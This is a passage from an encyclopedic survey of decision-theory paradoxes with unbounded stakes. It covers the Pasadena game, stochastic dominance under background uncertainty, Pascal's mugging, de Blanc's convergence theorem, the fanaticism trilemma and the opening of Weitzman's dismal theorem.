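| Toss at which losses stop growing (N) | Chance of the largest loss | Expected loss, doubling game | Expected loss, tripling game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 512 | 11 | about 228 |
| 20 | 1 in 524,288 | 21 | about 13,300 |
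| 47 | 1 in 70 trillion | 48 | about 756 million |
| 48 | 1 in 141 trillion | 49 | about 1.13 billion |

In the doubling game, people can disagree enormously about the cap on losses and still make the same choice. Anyone offered a gain of 100 to play should accept whether the cap is a thousand or 10²⁹. In the tripling game, someone offered a gain of a million should accept if the losses stop growing at toss 20 but refuse if they keep growing until toss 47. With the later cap, half of the expected loss comes from the largest loss, which has a probability of 1 in 70 trillion. No one could learn from a record of past games whether the cap is in the right place. Weitzman's theorem about climate catastrophe depends on a cap of this kind, a lower bound on consumption.

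### The Pasadena game

An act can have unlimited gains as well as unlimited losses. Harris Nover and Alan Hájek showed in 2004 that the expectation may then have no value at all, not even an infinite one. In their Pasadena game, the player again tosses a coin until it lands heads. If this takes an odd number of tosses n, the player wins 2ⁿ/n, and if it takes an even number, the player loses 2ⁿ/n. The first few payoffs are 2, −2, 8/3 and −4. Multiplied by their probabilities, they give the series

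1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

Added in this order, the series comes to about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). If each gain is followed by two losses instead of one, the same terms add up to about 0.35. With four losses after each gain the sum is 0, and with more than four it is negative. Reordering the terms can produce any total, because the gains alone add up to infinity and so do the losses.

Expected utility theory gives no reason to prefer one order to another, because it treats a gamble as an unordered set of outcomes with probabilities. The Pasadena game therefore has no expected utility, and the theory cannot compare it with a sure gain of 100, a sure loss of 100 or even another copy of itself. The case of rival gods raised the same problem, but here every payoff is finite.

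Nover and Hájek also described the Altadena game, which pays one unit more than the Pasadena game in every state. It is clearly better, but expected utility cannot rank it above the Pasadena game.

Mark Colyvan proposed relative expectation theory in 2008 to deal with such cases. The agent takes the difference in utility between two acts in each state and calculates the expectation of that difference, rather than a separate expectation for each act. Altadena is better than Pasadena by 1 in every state, so its relative expectation is 1. The reversed St Petersburg game and its improved version also differ by 1 in every state, so the theory correctly ranks the improved version higher.

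If two copies of a game use separate coins, comparing them state by state leads to another undefined sum. *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (Hayden Wilkinson, 2026) traces a stronger version of this method to Colyvan and Hájek and to Christopher Meacham. In that version, the agent compares results of the same rank, such as the median of one act with the median of the other. The two copies are then equally good, and a 10% chance of the reversed game is better than a 90% chance.

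Relative expectation theory cannot compare the Pasadena game with a sure payoff of zero, because the relative expectation is then just the ordinary expectation, which does not exist. It does rank the reversed St Petersburg game below any sure loss, however large. An agent who follows the theory should therefore still pay any fee to escape the game, and still faces the puzzle of the two copies.

### Whether real choices have this form

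The Pasadena game is hypothetical, but Wilkinson argues that the problem it raises, the lack of an expectation, also affects ordinary moral choices. His argument applies to people who count lives equally no matter when they occur, add up their value, and rank acts by expected total value.

One quick argument is that somebody might one day play a Pasadena game, and any positive probability of this would leave the value of the whole future without an expectation. He rejects this argument because a person may reasonably claim to know that nobody ever will.

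Wilkinson's main argument uses a model of the distant future in which life spreads to regions of space that the expansion of the universe eventually puts out of one another's reach, so no single disaster can destroy them all. Each region has some chance of dying out and at least as large a chance of founding another. The total amount of life has a very fat tail, and since life might on average be good or miserable, the value of the future has a fat tail in both directions. To simplify the calculation, he replaces this model with what he calls the Aquila game, in which the chance of a result beyond a given size only halves when the size quadruples. Neither the game nor any mixture that gives it positive probability has an expectation, so anyone with even the slightest belief in the model faces the problem in every choice.

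Wilkinson then tests several extensions of expected value theory. Relative expectation theory implies that two breakfast cereals are equally good if they have the same effect on the future, and that saving a child's life is better than doing nothing if the distant future stays the same. But it provides no ranking when two acts give humanity different probabilities of survival, because they then offer different chances of playing the Aquila game. Under Kenny Easwaran's weak expectation theory, a gamble's value is the figure that its average result approaches over many plays. The average for the Aquila game approaches no fixed figure, so this theory doesn't even rank the two cereals as equally good.

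The extension that Wilkinson favours, invariant value theory, does better. It removes slices of equal probability from the best and worst ends of the distribution, calculates the expectation of what remains, and takes the limit as the slices shrink. This gives the symmetrical Aquila game a value of 0. A version that compares acts in pairs can rank the options in all of Wilkinson's test cases. But it violates independence, the principle that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, should not change which is better. It also brings back the requirement to pay any fee. If the future is more likely to be good than bad, the slightest increase in the chance of having that future is worth more than any finite benefit to people alive now, and if it is more likely to be bad, the same increase is worse than losing any such benefit.

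The model is very speculative, and Wilkinson argues only that its probability should not be zero. That is enough for his conclusion because, in expected value theory, an undefined expectation under one unlikely hypothesis makes the overall expectation undefined. Someone who doubts that an unlikely hypothesis should have so much influence could take his result as a reason to stop ranking acts by expected value. Wilkinson acknowledges that a utility function flattening out enough in both directions would restore the missing expectations, though it would mean giving up risk neutrality.

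### Stochastic dominance and background uncertainty

*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2019) begins from a weaker principle, stochastic dominance. One act stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some level it is more likely. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a coin lands heads and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The tails ticket does not statewise dominate the heads ticket, because it pays nothing if the coin lands heads. But both tickets have an even chance of paying at least $1, and only the tails ticket can pay $2, so it stochastically dominates the heads ticket.

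Hardly anyone defends choosing a stochastically dominated act. Tarsney proposes that rationality requires only avoiding such acts, and knew of just one earlier advocate of this view, Charles Manski. Taken alone, this principle seems far too permissive, since it allows someone to prefer a 51% chance of saving 10 lives to a 50% chance of saving 1,000. Tarsney's main result is that the principle becomes much stricter once the agent accounts for her uncertainty about the rest of the world.

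In his example, the agent can either do nothing or take a gamble with an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death. The gamble has the higher expectation, 0.5 lives, but neither act dominates, because doing nothing is more likely to give a result of at least 0 and the gamble is more likely to give at least 2. Suppose the agent cares about the total value in the world, which is the result of her act plus a background amount that she does not know and that her choice does not affect.

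For any level of total value x, the gamble raises the total to x or above if it saves two lives and the background is less than 2 units below x. It lowers the total below x if it causes a death and the background is at x or less than 1 unit above it. Saving two lives and causing one death are equally likely, so the net effect depends on how likely the background is to be in each range. The first range is twice as wide, so the gamble makes reaching x more likely as long as the background's probability density doesn't change by more than a factor of two over the 3 units the ranges cover. If that is true for every x, the gamble stochastically dominates doing nothing.

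The background satisfies this condition if its tails are exponential or fatter and it is spread widely enough. A normal curve does not satisfy it, because its density falls by a larger factor with each equal step away from the centre. Tarsney proved that, at least for acts with finitely many possible results, an act with a higher expectation than another will dominate it if the background has suitable tails and is wide enough.

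Tarsney gave three reasons for thinking that the background has tails like this. First, nobody has grounds to think one very large total far more probable than the next. Second, the number of galaxies, and of beings who might live in them, has no known upper limit. Third, if a person is unsure which distribution is right, the one with the fattest tails determines the tails of the mixture. He also used a story to make it seem less odd that the welfare of beings in distant galaxies could affect whether someone should take a gamble on Earth. Methuselah, the only sentient being in his universe, can have 100 happy years for certain or a 10% chance of 1,500. Either choice seems reasonable. But if a magic box will later add or subtract a random number of years, typically in the thousands, the gamble gives him the better chance of reaching every total, including 100 years, so he no longer has a good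 reason to prefer the option that used to be safe.

The result does not hold when an act's advantage comes from a tiny probability of a huge payoff. A prize with probability p can raise the chance of reaching any level by at most p, however large the prize is. A likely small loss lowers the chance of reaching some levels by a fixed amount, which depends on how concentrated the background is. If p is below that amount, no prize is large enough to make the act dominant.

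Tarsney illustrated this with a background that has exponential tails and a 95% chance of being within 500 lives of its centre. One gamble has a 50% chance of causing a death and a chance p of saving two lives. Taking it has a higher expectation than doing nothing if p is above 25%, and dominates doing nothing if p is above about 25.2%. If the prize is 2,000 lives, the gamble has the higher expectation when p is above 0.025%, but dominates only when p is above about 0.3%, which is twelve times as high.

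### Stochastic dominance applied to losses

Reversing the signs turns this last example into a hazardous project that has an even chance of saving one life and a probability p of killing 2,000 people, and otherwise changes nothing. The expected number of lives saved is positive if p is below 1 in 4,000. Stochastic dominance gives two thresholds instead of one.

| Range with a 95% chance of containing the background | Agent must go ahead if p is below | Expectations are equal if p is | Agent must hold back if p is above |
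|---|---|---|---|
| within 500 lives of its centre | 1 in 54 million | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 333 |
| within 500,000 lives of its centre | 1 in 4,024 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 3,976 |

Between the two thresholds, either choice is permissible. With the narrower background, this gap covers almost every probability people would be likely to argue about. The gap nearly disappears when the background is a thousand times wider, and an agent who accepts only stochastic dominance then has to choose almost exactly as if she were maximising the expected number of lives.

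The reversed St Petersburg game also becomes less demanding. Without background uncertainty, a sure loss of 100 does not dominate the game, because the game offers a better chance of losing less than 100. An agent may therefore refuse to pay 100 to avoid playing, though she must still choose the improved version of the game over the unimproved one. Tarsney showed that background uncertainty sets a minimum price that an agent must be willing to pay to play the St Petersburg game for gains. For losses, it sets a minimum fee that she must be willing to pay to avoid playing. This fee is about 7.7 units with the narrower background in the table and about 17.5 with the wider one. Above that she may pay or refuse, whereas under expected-utility reasoning she must be willing to pay any amount.

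Luc Lauwers and Peter Vallentyne objected to using stochastic dominance for games like these. Restated for losses, their objection supposes that two reversed games are linked so that exactly one of them gives its smallest loss. Someone who takes half of each will lose 3, 5, 9 and so on, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. That is one unit worse than either game taken whole, although it is only their average. Tarsney replied that an average must lie between the things averaged in finite cases, but that we should not expect this when expectations are infinite.

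For real catastrophes, whether stochastic dominance requires a precaution depends heavily on how wide the background uncertainty is. Tarsney suggested that uncertainty about the total value in the universe spans at least the equivalent of a billion lives. If so, stochastic dominance requires giving up one life's worth of value to make an astronomically large loss less likely only if this lowers the probability of the loss by more than roughly one in a billion. For a sacrifice of a thousand lives' worth, the reduction would have to be about one in a million.

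These figures assume that the background is independent of the effects of the agent's act. That is reasonable for a factory accident but less so for human extinction, where the loss is the value that humanity's future would otherwise have had. If most of an agent's background uncertainty is about that same future, the background and the loss are not independent, and Tarsney's theorems do not apply. They still apply if enough of her uncertainty is about beings elsewhere in the universe, whom human extinction would not affect.

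## Pascal's mugging and very small probabilities

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for a little money and backs the request with a threat or promise that is unimaginably large but almost certainly false. The stake is finite, unlike salvation in Pascal's wager, and fixed, unlike the winnings in the St Petersburg game, so its expected value is finite. But that value can still exceed the amount requested, even if the victim hardly believes the stranger.

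### A threat and an offer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, described the first version in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger asks for five dollars and says that otherwise he will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. One arrow means exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 27. 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) about 7.6 trillion threes high, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger. Even if the victim's probability that the threat is real is a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible has letters and then a 1, multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by that probability hardly changes the number.

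Yudkowsky would not have paid, but he admitted that he could not satisfactorily explain what was wrong with the calculation. He worried that someone might build an AI that strictly followed such calculations instead of dismissing the stranger as a person would.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the threat into an offer. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times its contents the next day. Pascal thinks there is perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance that he will. The mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times, and Pascal replies that he is much less likely to see 20,000 livres than 100, since he doubts that the mugger has that much. The mugger then claims to have magical powers, and asks how likely it is that he has them and will keep any promise he makes that night, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The money in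 the wallet is worth one happy day to him, so a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would make the deal fair. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion, and Pascal hands over the wallet for an expected gain of about 99 days.

In the version with a threat, paying the price c is a safeguard against the threatened loss L, so an agent who maximises expected utility must pay whenever p × L is greater than c, where p is the amount by which refusing makes the loss more likely. If she settles on p before hearing how large L is, as Bostrom's Pascal did with the promise, some finite L will be large enough to make her pay.

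### Whether the probability falls fast enough

An agent can avoid this trap if the probability p that she gives a threat falls as its size L grows. Suppose five dollars is worth one millionth of a life, and she gives a probability of one in a billion to a threat to kill one person by magic. The table shows the expected number of deaths from refusing if p is inversely proportional to L, and if it falls more slowly, in inverse proportion to the square root of L.

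| People threatened | p falls in proportion to L | p falls in proportion to √L |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | one billionth | one billionth |
| 1 million | one billionth | one millionth |
| 1 trillion | one billionth | one thousandth |

In the middle column, the expected loss is always a thousandth of the price, so she should refuse every threat. In the last column, she should pay if the stranger threatens more than a million people. The argument for paying therefore fails if small threats are not worth paying for and p falls at least as fast as L grows. Several people have offered reasons to think p does fall that fast.

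One reason to think a threat becomes less credible as its number grows is that liars exaggerate. A liar can name a large number as easily as a small one, so a very large number is some evidence of lying. A reader of Yudkowsky's post argued that once the victim can no longer check or even imagine the number, its size is irrelevant. But it is hard to see why the probability should keep falling fast enough to stop the expected loss from growing. A stranger who threatens 10¹⁰⁰⁰ people would have to be at least 10⁹⁰⁰ times less credible than one who threatens 10¹⁰⁰, even though both claim much the same powers.

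Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, does not make probabilities fall as fast as losses can grow. In Solomonoff induction, a mathematical version of the razor, each extra binary digit (bit) in the shortest program for a hypothesis halves the hypothesis's initial probability. A short program can describe "a 1 followed by n zeros", and doubling n makes the program only about one bit longer. So the probability roughly halves while the number is squared. In the St Petersburg game, the payoff only doubles when the probability halves.

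Yudkowsky also considered penalising hypotheses for the memory and running time their programs need. This would make the stranger's simulation extremely improbable, but it would do the same to much of astronomy. The penalty would favour a program that paints tiny lights on a backdrop over one that simulates real galaxies, because the backdrop needs less memory.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a "leverage penalty" in a comment on the post. If a great many people exist, very few of them can be in a position to decide the fate of all the others. Anyone who seems to be in that position should therefore think it unlikely, and less likely the more people there are. The probability then falls in proportion to L, as required. Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* records Yudkowsky's objection that the penalty might also apply to hypotheses that are probable enough to take seriously. With a penalty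 of one in 10⁸⁰, for example, a person would need evidence 10⁸⁰ times more likely if the claim were true than if it were false just to cancel the penalty. The penalty is also harder to apply to Bostrom's mugger, who offers all the happy days to one person.

Another reply is that the possibilities cancel out, because paying might be just as likely to cause the deaths as refusing. Rival gods of equal probability cancel in the same way when their rewards and punishments are finite. However, the two probabilities would have to be almost equal, since any difference greater than c/L favours one of the acts. Another reader noted that people keep their word more often than chance, and with 3↑↑↑↑3 lives at stake even a minute tendency to do so is enough to stop the possibilities from cancelling.

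Refusing on principle, so as not to attract more muggers, doesn't help an expected-utility maximiser much either. Being robbed every day for the rest of her life would be a finite loss, and the stranger can always threaten a bigger one.

### De Blanc's theorem

Yudkowsky had discussed the problem in 2006 with Peter de Blanc, who later proved that it arises even without a mugger. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) showed that an agent with suitably broad beliefs and a computable utility function has well-defined expected utilities only if that function is bounded. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) extended de Blanc's result to an agent that repeatedly acts and observes what happens.

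The later theorem makes two main assumptions.

- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable environment, meaning every rule that a computer program could use to turn the agent's actions into observations. A computable formula must also supply a positive lower limit for each of these probabilities, such as 1/2ⁱ for the environment that program number i describes.
- Utility depends only on the agent's observations and is unbounded in a way that a program can check. For any number, some finite series of observations guarantees a utility above it, whatever the agent observes afterwards.

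The proof uses a sequence, B(n), that grows too fast for any program to calculate. B(n) is the largest number that any of the first n programs prints before it halts. De Blanc proved that B(n) exceeds any given computable function of n infinitely often. For each n, he then constructed an environment that runs the program with the largest output and gives the agent observations worth at least B(n), whatever the agent does. The environment also matches everything the agent has observed so far, so past evidence cannot rule it out.

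The probability of each such environment has a computable lower bound. B(n) grows faster than any computable function, so for infinitely many n the probability multiplied by the utility is at least 1. The expected utility is then a sum with infinitely many terms of 1 or more, so it has no finite total.

If utility is unbounded above, every policy therefore has an expected utility that is either infinite or undefined. If utility is unbounded below, every policy's expected utility is either minus infinity or undefined, and if it is unbounded in both directions, expected utility is always undefined. For an agent whose gains are capped but whose losses are not, every policy has an expected utility of minus infinity, so the policies tie, as they do in Pascal's table.

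Paying the mugger and refusing both lack a finite expected utility, so the theorem does not imply that anyone should pay. It also does not prove that unbounded utility is irrational, because an agent can give up a different assumption instead. De Blanc thought the most questionable assumption was that utility depends only on observations, which is like assuming that people care about their perceptions of their families and not about the families themselves. Without that assumption, whether expected utility exists depends on the utility function.

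He also described an unbounded utility function that causes no trouble. It sets the utility of a series of observations equal to the length of the shortest program that produces it. The theorem does not apply to this function because no program can calculate that length in general. A high utility requires a long program, which has a low probability, so probabilities fall faster than utilities rise. An agent could also consider only some computable environments, but de Blanc thought a bounded utility function might be the simplest remedy.

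### Fifty thousand trades with the devil

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) reached a related difficulty without assuming expected utility theory or anything about computable hypotheses. In their story, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade makes the prize ten times larger and reduces the chance of getting it by 0.1%.

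| Trades made | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | about 50% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade looks like an improvement, but someone who accepts all of them gives up a guaranteed year of life and almost certainly dies that night. Beckstead and Thomas showed that any theory of how good such gambles are must have at least one of three unattractive properties.

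- **Timidity:** in some cases a slight fall in the probability of a payoff outweighs any increase in its size, and this remains true however strictly one defines "slight".
- **Recklessness:** for any certain payoff and any positive probability, however tiny, there is a finite payoff large enough that a chance of it with that probability is better than the certain payoff. Philosophers now also call this fanaticism.
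- **Non-transitivity:** one gamble can be better than a second and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third.

If a theory is not timid, then at any point in the chain it allows a further slight reduction in probability in return for a large enough increase in the payoff. A finite number of these reductions can bring the probability from 1 down to any positive level. If the theory is also transitive, the last gamble must be better than the certain payoff at the start, which makes the theory fanatical. The numbers in the devil's table are only an example, and a person who insists on better terms gets a different chain that ends the same way.

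Beckstead and Thomas largely left non-transitivity to other philosophers. Its drawback is that a person in the story could prefer each ticket to the one before it and still want the first one back.

### The same chain for losses

The argument also works if the payoffs are years of suffering. Ten years of suffering with a probability of 0.999 seems worse than one year for certain, a hundred years with a probability of 0.999² seems worse still, and so on. Someone who accepts every step must prefer one year of suffering for certain to a chance of less than 1 in 10²¹ of suffering for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years. This is fanaticism about losses, the attitude that Yudkowsky's mugger exploits.

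A theory can be fanatical about gains and timid about losses, or the reverse. Under expected utility theory, an upper bound on utility prevents fanaticism about gains, and a lower bound prevents it about losses. An upper bound can protect an agent from Bostrom's mugger, who promises happiness. An agent who faces threats of unlimited suffering also needs a lower bound.

Beckstead and Thomas found timidity about losses especially hard to believe, because further years of misery don't seem to become less bad. It can also lead to extreme risk-seeking. They gave an example in the working paper that preceded their article (Beckstead and Thomas 2020). An agent chooses between two bets on a coin toss. In the first, 10 billion people suffer for a year if the coin lands heads, and one person has an enjoyable day if it lands tails. In the second, 10⁸⁰ people suffer for a year on heads, and one person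 has two enjoyable days on tails. If the suffering of 10 billion people is already close enough to the lower bound, timidity implies that the agent should choose the second bet, risking much greater suffering for one extra enjoyable day.

### Bounding the utility function

A bounded utility function limits what any mugger can threaten or promise, but it protects the agent only if the bound is low enough. If no loss can be more than a billion times as bad as losing five dollars, she should refuse to pay the mugger five dollars unless his threat has a probability above one in a billion. Bostrom's Pascal, who gave the mugger a one in 10 quadrillion chance of keeping his promise, should still hand over his wallet for a large enough offer unless no promise can be worth more than 10 quadrillion happy days to him.

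An upper bound on utility leads to extreme caution about gains. Suppose 10¹⁰ extra years of happy life already bring utility very close to the bound, and someone must choose between two gambles on a coin toss. The first gives 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. The first gamble can be better, because the additional happy years add less utility than the extra second of misery takes away.

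Another problem with bounding the value of the whole world is that the value of helping people then depends on events that nobody can affect. Greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty would have only trivial value if enough good things had happened in remote galaxies long ago. Beckstead and Thomas showed that timid theories in general have this dependence on distant events, unless they discount what happens far away.

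Bounded utility can also favor long shots. In one example, the historians of a utopia are almost certain that its past was as good as its present, but they cannot rule out a conspiracy to hide past horrors. One policy would modestly help everyone alive if the past was good. Another would help only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true. If the past was good, total utility is already close to its upper bound, so further benefits add almost nothing. The second policy can therefore have the higher expected utility, although it will almost certainly help nobody.

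Beckstead and Thomas also argued against timidity with a chain that changes the payoffs less abruptly. A rescue machine has a 10% chance of being activated, and would then save 1,000 lives. A new version would save 10,000, but it has a 1% failure rate and saves only 999 if it fails. This seems clearly better. The next version usually saves 100,000 lives and saves 998 if it fails. After a thousand such changes, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and saves nobody if it fails. Someone who approves of every change must prefer the last machine to the first. A timid theory has to reject a trade of this kind somewhere, even though each change at worst saves one fewer life in an unlikely case.

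### Ignoring small probabilities

An agent can instead keep her unbounded utilities and ignore outcomes whose probability is below some threshold. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a 1714 letter, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith (in 2014) and Bradley Monton (in 2019) have revived the idea, which Monton named Nicolausian discounting. With a threshold of one in a million, both victims could keep their money whatever the muggers said.

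Beckstead and Thomas objected that the result depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. An even chance of ten happy years is well above the threshold if it counts as a single outcome. But the ten years could pass in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold, and an agent who treated these as separate outcomes would ignore them all. Ignoring outcomes can also make an agent indifferent between two acts when one is better in some unlikely state and they are equally good in all others. Monton suggested using dominance to break such ties, but dominance doesn't apply when the better act is slightly worse in some other state.

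Beckstead and Thomas therefore proposed a better version, which they called tail discounting. The agent orders the possible outcomes from worst to best and sets aside the extreme outcomes at each end that have a total probability below the threshold. She compares acts by the expected value of what remains, and uses the extremes only to break ties. How she divides the outcomes then matters much less, but tiny differences in probability near the threshold matter enormously. A chance just below the threshold of saving 10⁸⁰ lives is no better than a chance just above it of saving one life. For losses, a chance of 10⁸⁰ people suffering for a year can be no worse than a very slightly higher chance of one person suffering for an hour.

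Wherever the threshold is set, betting on a probability just above it seems hardly more sensible than betting on one just below it. If the threshold is 0.00001, for instance, the agent ignores any smaller probability, but a probability of 0.000011 can still justify giving up any certain good for a large enough prize.

Ignoring probabilities below a threshold can also go wrong when people take a risk repeatedly. With a threshold of one in a million, an agent would ignore a one-in-two-million chance of disaster. If she takes that risk a million times, the chance of at least one disaster is about 39%. She can avoid this mistake by applying the threshold to the whole series, but then she needs a rule for which acts belong to the same series.

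### Accepting fanaticism

Some philosophers think the alternatives to fanaticism are worse. Wilkinson defended fanaticism in 2022, arguing in part that rejecting it makes the value of an act depend in strange ways on distant times and places. Kowalczyk reports in *Saving Fanaticism* that Wilkinson also argued that people's discomfort with fanaticism is poor evidence against it, because people fail to distinguish between very small probabilities.

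Kowalczyk's own argument, in a paper forthcoming in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, applies only to rescues. A volcano threatens two islands, one with one inhabitant and one with four. The captain of the only rescue boat can try to reach only one island. She is certain to reach the small one if she tries, but has only a one-in-three chance of reaching the large one. Suppose first that she does not know who is alone on the small island, and that each of the five people is equally likely to be.

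| Destination | Each person's chance of rescue |
|---|---|
| Small island | 1/5 = 3/15 |
| Large island | 4/5 × 1/3 = 4/15 |

Heading for the large island seems better because it gives everyone a better chance of being saved. Finding out who is on which island should not change this, because everyone's survival matters equally and the information doesn't change how many people each choice would save in any state of the sea. The same reasoning works for any populations. If the small island has n people, the large one has m, and the chance of reaching the large one is p, then everyone has a better chance with the large island whenever p × m is greater than n. Even with a one-in-a-billion chance of reaching the large island, the captain should leave one person on the small island to die if the large island has more than a billion inhabitants.

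This argument poses a particular problem for people who ignore small probabilities. Even they would normally prefer a greater chance of being rescued to a smaller one, and the captain's choice gives everyone a greater chance. Kowalczyk concedes that the argument is about which act is better, and that an argument about what the captain ought to do might be less compelling.

The reasoning runs into trouble when infinitely many people are in danger, a kind of difficulty that Russell raised for fanaticism in 2023. In Kowalczyk's example, they stand in an endless row, and two methods of rescue have the same probabilities of saving one person, two people, four people and so on. The first method always starts at the front of the row. The second saves person 2 if it saves one person, persons 3 and 4 if it saves two, persons 5 to 8 if it saves four, and so on. Both methods have the same chance of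 saving any given number of people, so they seem equally good. Yet everyone has a better chance under the first method. Person 1 is always saved by the first method and never by the second, and everyone else is twice as likely to be saved by the first. Person 2, for example, has a two-thirds chance under the first method and a one-third chance under the second. The principle that a greater chance for everyone is better therefore conflicts with the principle that it doesn't matter who is saved.

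Beckstead and Thomas raised two further objections to fanaticism. They showed that on every fanatical theory, whether or not it uses expected utility, some games like the St Petersburg game are better than each of their possible results. They also showed that fanaticism leads back to infinite stakes, because if a tiny chance of a large enough finite payoff is better than a certain good, the same chance of an infinite payoff must be better still. The 2020 paper describes a civilisation that has the resources to build a utopia but spends nearly all of them on finding a way to achieve infinite value, because it can never be completely certain that this is impossible.

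People who reject fanaticism may still have trouble avoiding it. Suppose someone is unsure which moral theory is right, and both she and every theory she takes seriously rank gambles by expected utility. Suppose also that she prefers one act to another whenever all these theories rank it at least as high and some rank it higher. Her utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs. If even one theory's utility function has no upper bound, the sum normally has none either, so a slight belief in one fanatical theory makes her preferences fanatical. She could avoid this by following only the theory she finds most probable, but under that rule Rendall's householder would listen only to the adviser she trusted more and go without fire insurance.

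Kowalczyk thinks that people can accept fanaticism and still reasonably doubt particular fanatical conclusions. Suppose a reliable expert estimates that a donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives. The expected number of lives saved is 1.25. But if the estimate could be off by 1 in 100 quadrillion in either direction, the expected number could be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25, so the donor cannot tell whether the gamble is better than saving one life for certain. An error of that size would make no practical difference to a risk of 1%.

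### Ordinary risks with large stakes

*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a 2015 post on the forum LessWrong, criticized the growing use of "Pascal's mugging" for any argument that combines a low probability with huge stakes. A 10% risk of disaster is not a Pascal's mugging, however large the loss. If going ahead gains b when no disaster occurs, holding back is better at a 10% risk if the loss is more than 9b, and at a 1% risk if it is more than 99b. Neither conclusion requires a loss as large as 3↑↑↑↑3 deaths. A person can accept both conclusions and still refuse to pay a mugger, because the loss can be far below a reasonable bound on utility and the probability is far above any threshold she would need for ignoring muggers. To reject the estimate of 1% or 10%, she needs evidence about the risk.

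Some real arguments come closer to the mugging. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint and appeals to plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday act will affect it. Kowalczyk cites Bostrom's suggestion that lowering the risk of human extinction by one millionth of one percent might be worth a hundred times as much as saving a million lives. The total risk of extinction could be large, but the p in a donor's calculation is the amount by which her donation lowers that risk, which is one in 100 million.

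A rule of ignoring very small changes in probability does not affect a government that can stop a project with a 1% chance of disaster, since its decision changes the risk by the full 1%. It is less clear whether a donor who can change a risk only very slightly should follow the rule. If a million people could each lower a risk by one in 100 million, together they would lower it by 1%, but under the rule none of them would have a reason to act.

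## Weitzman's dismal theorem on climate catastrophe

The dismal theorem, published in 2009 by the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman, is a result in climate economics about the value of protecting people in the distant future against disaster. Under its assumptions, one extra unit of future consumption can be worth an unlimited amount of present consumption, even though every possible loss is finite. Weitzman derived this from ordinary statistics and the limited data people have on how bad the future could be, whereas Pascal's mugger gets the same effect by naming an absurdly large number.

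### Consumption two centuries from now

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, used a model with two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. A representative person consumes 1 unit now and C units later, where C is what remains after climate damage. The person's utility function has constant relative risk aversion:

U(C) = C^(1−η)/(1−η).

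The number η measures risk aversion. At consumption level C, marginal utility (the rate at which extra consumption adds utility) is C^(−η). Weitzman used η = 2 in his examples. With that value, halving consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable, and cutting consumption to a hundredth makes it 10,000 times as valuable.

Weitzman asked how much present consumption this person would give up for each unit of a small, certain increase in future consumption. The answer is β times the expected value of C^(−η), where β is the weight the person gives to future utility. This amount is large if there is a substantial chance that people in the future will be very poor.

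The calculation is easier with Y, the natural logarithm of C. If Y is 0, future consumption is the same as today's, and each fall of 1 in Y divides consumption by about 2.7. Marginal utility is e^(−ηY), so it grows exponentially as Y falls. If Y follows a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, the price is

β × e^(−ημ + η²s²/2).

This is finite for every s but rises very quickly. Suppose η is 2, β is 1 and μ is 2, which corresponds to growth of about 1% a year for two centuries.

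| Standard deviation s | Price of one sure unit of future consumption |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 55 |
| 3 | 1.2 million |

Economists had often used formulas like this, treating s as known. Weitzman treated it as unknown and loosely compared it to the strength of the climate's response to greenhouse gases.

### Learning the scale from limited data

Suppose the person estimates s from n observations of Y, which Weitzman interpreted as the findings of n scientific studies. Before seeing them, the person assigns probability density to values of s in proportion to a power of 1/s. Weitzman chose this prior distribution because it keeps the same form whatever the unit of measurement, and so favours no particular scale. After the person updates on the data, the density falls as 1/s^m for large s, where m is n plus the exponent of the prior. More data raise m and make large values of s much less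 probable, but with any finite amount of data the density still falls only as a power of s.

The person must now average the price over all possible values of s. The price contains e^(η²s²/2), which grows faster than any power of s, so the average is infinite.

The same result appears in the distribution of Y. Averaging normal curves of different widths gives a Student-t distribution, which looks almost like a normal curve in the middle but has a fat tail, where the density falls as 1/|Y|^m. With ten observations and a prior of 1/s, m is 11, so doubling the distance from the centre divides the density by about 2,000. But with η = 2, marginal utility rises from about 485 million at Y = −10 to the square of that number at Y = −20. Marginal utility grows exponentially as Y falls, faster than the density shrinks, so their product grows without limit.

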